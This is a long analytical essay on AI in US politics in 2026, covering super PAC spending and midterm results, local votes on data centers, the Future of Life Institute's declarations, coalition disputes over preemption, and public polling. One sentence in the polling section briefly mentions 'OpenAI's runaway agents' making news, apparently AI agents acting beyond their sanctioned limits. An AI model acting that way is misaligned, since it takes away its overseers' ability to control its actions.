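Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and Bores came second. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech, "when it comes to protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment." He had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner also supports frontier regulation. Public First spent more, and its preferred candidate lost.

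Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks Leading the Future's attacks on Bores backfired. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks did make Bores nationally known, and he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But pro-safety super PACs spent more than twice as much promoting him as Leading the Future spent attacking him, which could also explain his rise. Encode had supported the same kind of laws as Bores, so Calvin had reason to prefer the explanation that embarrasses the industry.

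There is also little sign that AI money beat Bores. Lasher had the support of Nadler, Governor Hochul and Bloomberg, and observers expected him to win. Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

The signal to other politicians was also mixed. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million in attack ads, but also that Public First might spend more than that in response and that a candidate with Bores's views won the seat.

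### After New York

Sledge calculated that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, so about two-fifths of that went to the Bores race. A week before election day, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

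*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for this kind of spending. Crypto super PACs follow what White calls a "back the winners" strategy, giving fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards allies and improves the super PACs' record. Fairshake's preferred candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake could then boast of a success rate of about 92 percent.

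Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. That money can't have changed who won, but it may have bought goodwill with people who will help write a federal AI law. Michael Beckel, a campaign finance researcher, told KERA News (2026) that this type of spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress drafts legislation. If the spending did have an effect, it would show up in committee votes in 2027.

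The two large networks rarely campaigned on AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided the very issue they're trying to influence". Voters who saw the ads probably didn't know they had anything to do with AI, so the results of these races are weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulated. Races in which Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent money are better evidence, because those groups did attack candidates over AI.

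### The results in November

The table lists the contests that Gage identifies as the main tests for each camp.

| Committees | Candidates for whom the spending got the desired result | Candidates for whom it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida), plus candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) |
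| Public First's support for Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Public First's support for Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together's attacks | Jon Husted (R, Ohio Senate), Roger Marshall (R, Kansas Senate), Juan Ciscomani (R, Arizona), Tom Barrett (R, Michigan), Derrick Van Orden (R, Wisconsin), Rob Bresnahan (R, Pennsylvania) | None |
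| Guardrails Alliance's attacks | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (R, Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (D, California) | None |

Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other general election candidate. Estimates range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some count only spending that had reached the official record. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Buckhout's defeat is weaker evidence that the network's spending was ineffective. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the network had spent its $509,000 on her during the Republican primary, which she won. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her.

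Several of Public First's losses look similar. It spent $960,000 to help Marques win the Republican nomination in an Alabama district that had been Democratic. He won the nomination but lost to the incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

Its Democrats are a bigger gain for AI safety advocates. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be able to write federal bills. Curi credits Rutinel with sponsoring the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, apparently Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican he unseated. AI safety groups had done little for California's anti-discrimination bill, but their largest donor network helped elect Rutinel, whom AI ethics advocates would also want in Congress.

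Alliance for a Better Future did no better than Leading the Future in the Senate races. It supported Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa, Marshall in Kansas and Susan Collins in Maine, who all lost. Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who had the support of Guardrails Alliance and wants to ban superintelligence.

### The votes on data centers

Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by Gage's count. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A later count by Huq put it at 46 of 47.

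The measures varied. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data center companies that seek tax breaks. Elsewhere people voted for temporary moratoriums, some aimed at a project already under way.

These votes are better evidence of public opinion on data centers than any congressional race, because people were voting on data centers rather than on a candidate with a party label. But the towns that held them are not a random sample, because opponents usually organize a measure where a developer has proposed something unpopular and they think they can win. People can also vote against a data center because of noise, water or their electricity bill without having a view on dangerous AI models. The totals for AI super PACs cover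 only federal candidates, so they don't show what either side spent on these measures.

### Did the money change who won?

The AI populists' record does not prove that their approach works. The two committees' 11 wins were against 10 candidates, because both targeted Husted. They also chose whom to attack, and a committee that picks vulnerable opponents will have a good record even if its ads persuade nobody. White made the same criticism of Fairshake for picking likely winners.

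A perfect record would be unsurprising if the targets were already very likely to lose. If each had a 90 percent chance of losing anyway and the results were independent, all 11 would lose about 31 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance each, all 11 would lose about 9 percent of the time. Counting Husted once raises these figures to 35 and 11 percent.

On the morning after the election, White still listed Flint's race in Montana, Feely's in Arizona and Gomez's in California as too close to call. If those three had an even chance of losing and the other seven had a 90 percent chance, all ten candidates would lose about 6 percent of the time. That result would be fairly impressive if the races were really independent.

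The races weren't independent, because a national swing moves many races in the same direction at once. In a made-up example, a strong night and an ordinary night for Democrats are equally likely, and each of ten Republicans has a 95 percent chance of losing on the strong night but only a 50 percent chance on the ordinary one. Each Republican's average chance of losing is 72.5 percent, so someone who treated the races as independent would calculate a 4 percent chance that all ten lose. The true chance is about 30 percent, because they tend to lose together on a strong night. Given a strong night, the chance is about 60 percent, even with no AI money.

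In 2026 Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Texas, Iowa, Ohio and South Carolina. This swing makes it hard to blame Leading the Future's defeats on its money or on AI, because all three of its losing candidates were Republicans. In Florida, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Moskowitz, who won, while Public First had backed the Republican Singer.

Gomez, a Democratic incumbent, is the only target whose defeat can't be explained by a swing toward Democrats. The race was close enough that Guardrails Alliance's ads may have decided it, but his opponent's campaign or a general impatience with incumbents may have done so instead. One race isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

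A committee could get better evidence by choosing at random which households or television markets see its ads, then comparing votes or survey answers between those that saw them and those that didn't. Researchers could also use geography, for example by comparing the two parts of a district that lies in two television markets when the ads ran in only one. If neither method is possible, they could compare the change in the vote in targeted districts with the change in similar districts that nobody targeted. This would remove most of the national swing, but not the bias from committees choosing opponents they already thought were weak. One percentage point is enough to decide a close race, but an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect with only ten candidates.

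The evidence so far suggests that the AI industry's money did not protect candidates from a bad year, and that attacking Bores brought the industry no obvious policy gain. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future disagrees, saying that it is committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 will be the real test.

### Can Public First still work with both parties?

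Public First set up a separate arm for each party because it wants both parties to support binding rules on frontier developers. Nearly all the candidates it backed who won competitive races in November were Democrats. Ricketts was the exception, but Public First had spent only $263,000 on him, all of it during his primary. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

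Most of the ads never mentioned AI, and Republicans who had the industry's support lost too, so these losses don't show that Republican voters punish candidates for supporting AI safeguards. But they leave AI safety advocates with fewer Republicans to talk to. Collins, who cosponsored Blackburn's 2025 amendment to remove the moratorium, will no longer be in the Senate, where Democrats still need Republican votes to pass most bills.

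A Democratic wave removes Republicans from competitive districts first, the kind of seats where Public First lost. Most of the Republicans who remain have more to fear from a primary than from a Democrat. Public First could therefore gain more lasting influence by supporting Republicans in primaries for safe seats, but by July Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, about twice as much as Public First. In Texas, American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related spending in congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

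The AI populists' success could make this harder. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, and Gage writes that they want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If voters come to see Democrats that way, a Republican who supports strict rules will seem to be helping the other party. Fiefia overcame that problem in Utah's Republican primary, but he was running for the state legislature, where he was already known for his work on AI and could present the White House as the outsider.

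## What do the allies agree on, and what divides them?

The large super PACs mostly kept AI out of their advertisements, but by the midterms a much broader group had signed public statements about it. The Future of Life Institute organized two joint texts, a one-sentence statement on superintelligence in October 2025 and a longer declaration of principles in March 2026. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed both. The signers agree on many things AI companies should not do, but they agree much less on who should enforce those limits.

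### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute released it on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Early signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

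Silicon Valley ignored the institute's 2023 pause letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Unlike that letter, the statement has no time limit and is not addressed to anyone in particular, so people could sign it without agreeing on whether Congress, a treaty or the companies themselves should impose the ban.

The Reverend Johnnie Moore was a notable signer. In May 2025, he and other ministers told Trump that America must win the AI race, and they did not ask for a ban on anything. Five months later, he called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", as quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a repost of the institute's launch announcement.

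Even in that announcement, supporters described the demand differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban it". The difference mattered in practice once Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The statement concerns AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the bill would also ban systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, so a person could sign the statement and consistently oppose the bill.

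### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. Nguyen (2026) reports in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that union representatives were alongside church leaders and conservative academics. Progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president met MAGA media figures. Tegmark had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen, but the full guest list remains private. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped draft the declaration.

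The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies dominate other meetings through their size and money. By contrast, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed the 23 principles for AI research that came out of the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran large companies racing one another, and that the US government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

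The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4. It contains 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | An off switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
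| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts; labels on realistic AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

Signers interpret these principles through their own political concerns. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". Alan Minsky, head of the Progressive Democrats of America, spoke to Nguyen about the unfair distribution of wealth and executives' contempt for the idea that protection should come before profit.

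Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle had the support of 94 percent of the 90 attendees. This is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests, and the text came from earlier workshops. The principles are also general. Few people would defend a company's right to exploit children, for example, and most voters in a poll for the institute liked the principles too.

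The declaration has no principle on collective bargaining or on discrimination, the issue that matters most to many AI ethics advocates.

Labor's endorsement of the declaration was cautious. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed it, but the federation itself did not, and The Verge corrected an early version of Nguyen's article that had named the federation instead. In a separate statement, the Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and added eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights and protection for workers' civil rights. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

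So far, 908 people and 313 organizations have signed. They include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, so the ban on industry covered drafting but not signing.

### Where the agreement runs out

The declaration does not mention preemption. Its closest principle is that AI companies should not be exempt from regulatory oversight. That principle seems to rule out the 2025 moratorium, but it does not settle whether a strict federal law on frontier models may replace state laws.

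The Great American AI Act tested how far the allies agreed in June 2026, because it combined audits of leading developers with a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four other House supporters, two from each party. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft. At a press conference held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the progressive law professor Zephyr Teachout attacked "an incredibly broad preemption regime," according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

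The commentator Anton Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks AI safety groups rejected it partly because of their allies. He writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation's ads against Trahan left out the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ad ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. In his view, child safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI, so a group that depends on them can't accept such a deal either. He acknowledges that AI safety groups also rejected the draft because they expect better offers if they wait, and he doubts the bill would have passed anyway.

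By September the allies had a common position. Twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 asking for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that would let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signers included Encode, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, but no unions. The signers warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". That wording does not rule out a trade for stronger ones, and the Senate draft that Stan had summarized two days earlier offered a power to block unsafe models in return for preemption.

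Neither the declaration nor the September letter mentions data centers. Chow and Booth's TIME article *The People vs AI* describes nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who gathered in Virginia to oppose data centers over their environmental and social effects. But a national ban would set Sanders against the construction unions and split AI safety advocates over China, so the institute could keep all of them as allies only by avoiding the subject.

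Joe Allen told Nguyen that people in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI should not control lethal weapons alone, but the published declaration is narrower. It mentions only weapons of mass destruction, which AI systems must not be able to control. That clause would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets. The drafters may have thought their general principle of "meaningful human control" covered it, or they may have wanted to avoid a fight with people who support the military's use of AI. The omission mattered because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over autonomous weapons that same week.

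Enforcing a ban on superintelligence is the hardest issue for the allies to agree on. The declaration demands independent oversight with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override", but doesn't say who would have that authority. Sanders and Casar would give it to a new federal department. The Trump allies who signed the Humans First letter in May want the current administration to approve models, while Hawley and Blumenthal would start with tests at the Department of Energy. Under all three proposals, the officials in charge would answer to the president, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. A ban in one country would also leave others free to build superintelligence. A treaty could address that, but it would probably require international inspections, which many nationalists would resist.

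The allies agree more easily on liability. Three of the declaration's principles concern legal responsibility, and Hawley, the unions and many AI safety advocates all want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Courts decide liability cases, so nobody has to trust a president from another party to run a licensing agency.

### Do AI safety advocates need these allies?

Supporters of the alliances argue that the inside strategy has failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, argues that AI safety advocates have already tried relying on a few well-connected experts and that it isn't working. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, said that people who refuse to take up the public's other concerns are "not getting anywhere". Even Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, concedes that politicians now have much less use for neutral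 experts, and that advocates therefore need alliances and political capital.

The record mostly supports them. Experts helped win the reporting rule in Biden's order, but it lasted less than 15 months because no organized group of voters would punish Trump for repealing it. Experts were more effective in California, where Newsom's panel shaped SB 53, but a broad coalition also supported the bill.

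Another argument is that populist anger about AI exists whether or not AI safety advocates want it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the movement "is happening regardless" and that a broad coalition requires ideological discomfort. It cites the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The example is awkward because Navalny's own liberal party expelled him over his nationalist activities. Alexander McCoy, who recruited progressives for Humans First, similarly told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that organize will shape what it does.

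Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from the same public mood. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that senators took opposition to the moratorium seriously because they believed it was genuine. If AI safety funders start organizing that anger, opponents can dismiss all of it as astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign. He would rather see separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists who care about copyright or young people fighting AI-made images of child abuse. He accepts partners as well, but objects to AI safety groups building or leading a mass movement.

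McCoy also thinks the allies are fighting the same problem: a group of unaccountable investors and executives trying to concentrate power in their companies. He calls lost jobs, surveillance, data centers and harm to children "symptoms" of it, and thinks people who fear extinction have been describing the same problem from another angle. A company that had to answer to workers, customers and courts might indeed find it harder to take reckless risks.

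Weakening powerful companies does not always make AI safer. Breaking up a monopoly, for example, could create more competitors racing to build the same dangerous system. A government could also build it. Leicht similarly objects that many policies satisfy voters who want AI regulation without making much progress on safety.

Leicht fears that the original aim will get lost. Hostility to corporations, concern about bias and environmental worries are easier to organize around than loss of control, so they could take over a movement that AI safety advocates started. A mass movement is also bad at changing its demands, while the right policy on AI changes often. In 2025 Leicht cited a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which he considered already unworkable. A year later Sanders put the same number in his bill. Anthropic also used it in its own draft, so populists aren't the only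 people who hold on to old thresholds.

Supporters of the alliance reply that there is little public concern about extinction to dilute. A 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Without allies, supporters say, extinction risk might never be addressed in a bill.

The allies' campaigns give evidence for both sides. The advertisements against Trahan fit Leicht's prediction, because an AI safety group attacked a bill on frontier models without discussing frontier models. In the September letter, though, the AI safety advocates' partners Common Cause and Consumer Reports adopted the advocates' main concern, telling the Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

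Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI argues that advocates can talk to lawmakers about extinction without raising other issues first. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that people had advised the group to focus on "current issues". It told British lawmakers plainly about extinction instead, and 112 of the more than 150 it briefed came to support its campaign. This is good evidence that politicians will listen to the argument, but weaker evidence that they would pass a strict law over the industry's objections, because supporting a campaign is much easier than passing such a law.

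A mass movement also attracts people its organizers can't control. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that opponents would use any such act against every AI safety group. Transformer counters that political organizing gives frightened people something to do other than violence, and that decades of climate activism did not lead to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected.

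### Partisanship, access and early exits

Many AI safety advocates worry most about becoming identified with one party. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another forum post, by a left-wing writer, says advocates will be in serious trouble if AI becomes a left-right issue, and that this is "almost inevitably" happening. An alliance with unions and progressives could speed this up, and advocates could lose their access to Republicans. Leicht reported in 2025 that senior administration officials were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissing advice they could trace to the main funders.

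Supporters of a broad coalition answer that allies on both sides are the best protection against this. A reader commenting on Transformer's article argued that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration, and suggested presenting mass unemployment and extinction in terms that matter to the right. Bannon and Kremer can do that with more credibility than a Berkeley researcher. But they mostly press the White House from outside, so they don't fully replace the lost access.

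The allies might also leave once they have what they want. Blackburn nearly did in 2025, when she briefly accepted a moratorium that seemed to spare children and musicians, and Common Sense Media made its own deal with OpenAI six months later. Leicht worries instead that the partners will stay and veto a compromise that AI safety advocates would accept. Both can happen, since a parents' group might accept a carve-out for children while a union refuses any preemption. Joint commitments make an early exit more embarrassing. Common Sense Media signed the September letter, so if it accepted less, it would have to explain why publicly.

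### Working with Bannon

Some people on the left oppose this alliance whatever it achieves. Bannon was Trump's chief strategist and went to jail for refusing to testify about the effort to overturn the 2020 election. Kremer helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Spitfire News objects mainly that the left "rarely gets a say" in what happens after a bill passes. Republicans need Democratic votes to pass these laws, but the Trump administration would carry out the federal ones, and officials such as DeSantis might enforce the state ones.

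McCoy said that he had made "weird bedfellows" and disagreed with some of them about practically everything else. Javorsky told Nguyen that people in New Orleans kept saying they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. Weingarten had a more practical reason. Teachers alone can put only limited pressure on lawmakers, but she thinks a coalition with other unions, churches and some Republicans would make lawmakers nervous.

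These replies are persuasive to people who expect a catastrophe, but much less so to people who think Trump's administration is the emergency. Spitfire's objection would apply to any federal law passed before 2029, including one that Democrats wrote alone. A law could reduce the danger by letting families sue, as California's Adam's Law does, or by defining banned conduct narrowly. Many progressives would not accept a vague law that depends on officials' judgment, because they don't trust those officials enough.

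Conservatives also had doubts. During the Humans First town hall in Manhattan in March 2026, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. A month later the group gave up on combining left and right and relaunched under Kremer as an organization of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer said the original plan was a great idea in theory, but "the left and the right operate in completely different ways", even in their vocabulary.

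Suspicion continued after the relaunch. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, claimed that effective altruists had packaged their regulatory program to sell it to the right. The group's early money did come from Open Philanthropy. Kremer answered that Humans First had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined and that she had taken nothing from Moskovitz. Despite her evident sincerity, the group faced the astroturfing charge that Leicht had predicted eight months earlier.

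The left-wing forum writer had proposed a looser arrangement, "supportive non-coordination", in which each side organizes its own people honestly and nobody pretends to be a conservative or a leftist. Something like it has emerged. In May, Trump's allies wrote to him asking for mandatory testing of the most powerful models, and in September a mostly progressive and nonpartisan group wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory audits. Brendan Steinhauser signed the first letter, and his Alliance for Secure AI signed the second.

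## Is this a realignment of voters or an alliance of organizations?

Political scientists reserve the word "realignment" for the rare periods when large numbers of voters change parties and don't go back. By that standard, the change since 2024 is an alliance of organizations. Voters in both parties worry about AI, but there is little evidence that it has made many of them change parties. Campaign groups can change partners much faster than voters change parties, and many did so within weeks during the moratorium fight.

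### How an issue comes to divide the parties

The political scientist V. O. Key introduced the idea of a critical election in *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955). In such an election, voters care unusually deeply about the outcome, many of them take part, and they divide between the parties along new lines that last for several elections. One of his examples was New England in 1928, when the Democrats nominated a Catholic, Al Smith. Industrial towns with many Catholic voters swung to the party and stayed with it. Key later added that groups of voters can also shift gradually over decades.

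*Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's study of race, describes how a single issue can realign voters. In the 1950s, both parties contained supporters and opponents of civil rights. Politicians were the first to divide along party lines. Liberal Democrats won many Senate seats in 1958, some of them from moderate Republicans, and in 1964 the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Activists followed, ordinary voters noticed that the parties now differed, and over the years many of them changed sides. Most issues never get this far, but Carmines and Stimson thought an issue had a better chance if people could respond to it by instinct, without technical knowledge.

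AI could take this path, or it could keep splitting both parties, with many Democrats and Republicans sharing a view but still voting for their usual party. An alliance of organizations requires even less change from voters. For example, Bannon and Rice signed the same declaration without their admirers having to vote differently.

### What Democrats and Republicans say

Sixty-four percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same share, 63 percent, in a February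 survey. OpenAI's runaway agents made news between the two polls, but they don't seem to have changed many minds on this question.

Other poll questions get similar answers. Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* reports that 55 percent of respondents in a spring 2026 Quinnipiac poll saw AI as a force for harm rather than good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 18 percent expected a positive one, and most of the rest expected equal positive and negative effects.

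The size of the partisan gap on AI depends on the question. Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally uneasy about AI in daily life, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that they differ more about what the government should do. An academic poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* found a smaller gap on strict regulation, which was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for ideology, race, education and other traits. But ideology and party now overlap so heavily that controlling for ideology removes much of what people mean by partisanship.

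| Poll | Sample | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Cobb County Courier | US adults | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| Cobb County Courier | US adults | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
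| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | Oppose new data centers in their area | 69% | 54% |

In every row of the table, at least half of each party takes the worried side. The issue divides both parties internally, Republicans more than Democrats.

The partisan gap over AI regulation is older than the Trump coalition's embrace of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys in 2022 and 2023, found that Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar views of what AI would do, but that Republicans were less willing to regulate it. Even so, a majority of the Republicans supported regulation by the second survey.

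From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, but the gap had closed by June 2025. Democrats may since have become the more worried party. In early 2026, 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Pew and Annenberg asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But if voters take cues from politicians, one would expect some movement in this direction after Trump sided with the industry.

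### Do voters oppose preemption?

Preemption is harder to poll because few people have thought about which level of government should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28 percent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent chose Congress and 11 percent chose the president.

The most thorough study is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Nationally, 62 percent of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

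Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions on AI, and asked whether this would make the respondent more or less likely to support the candidate. They assigned the party and the position at random, which let them separate the two effects. Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, supporting limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates, even among Republican-leaning voters. In blue states, Republican-leaning voters favored Republicans who took that position.

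This fits the behavior of Republican governors and attorneys general, who mostly answer to voters in red states. But people who say they are "less likely" to support a candidate often vote for that candidate anyway, and Toscano and Stone recommend taking such answers "with a grain of salt". The preemption question also mentioned only limits on state laws, with nothing in return, so the responses are better evidence about the 2025 moratorium than about a bill like the Great American AI Act, which would add federal audits.

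### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026, shortly before it released the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Respondents chose between two visions. In one, AI serves people instead of replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protections, nobody gains too much power, and companies answer for harm. In the other, progress moves fast, the government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 percent preferred the first vision and 10 percent the second. Seventy-three percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose the first.

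This is advocacy research, and the choice was lopsided. The first vision combines several popular aims and mentions no drawbacks. The second leaves out the benefits its supporters promise, such as new medicines, economic growth and a lead over China, so it is a poor summary of Andreessen's case. Someone who cared only about children's safety would have had to choose the first vision, even if they opposed limits on corporate power.

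The institute also asked people to rate their agreement with separate principles, and 69 percent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, while 9 percent disagreed. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, especially on subjects they know little about, so the true margin is probably smaller.

Still, the wording did not create the majority. Fox News included the other side's best argument when it asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. The AI Policy Institute, another group that wants stricter rules, found that 72 percent of each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). None of these polls can show how much voters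 would give up for safety, or whether they would punish a politician who disagreed.

### Electricity bills, jobs or extinction?

An opinion affects an election only if people care enough to vote on it. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Yet in NBC's October poll, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal found that AI came last among the drivers of people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

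These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. The 56 percent figure includes everyone who called AI or data centers "major," while the smaller figures include only those who put them first. Although AI had not decided their vote, Buchanan's respondents listed AI companies and data centers among the industries Democrats should crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies.

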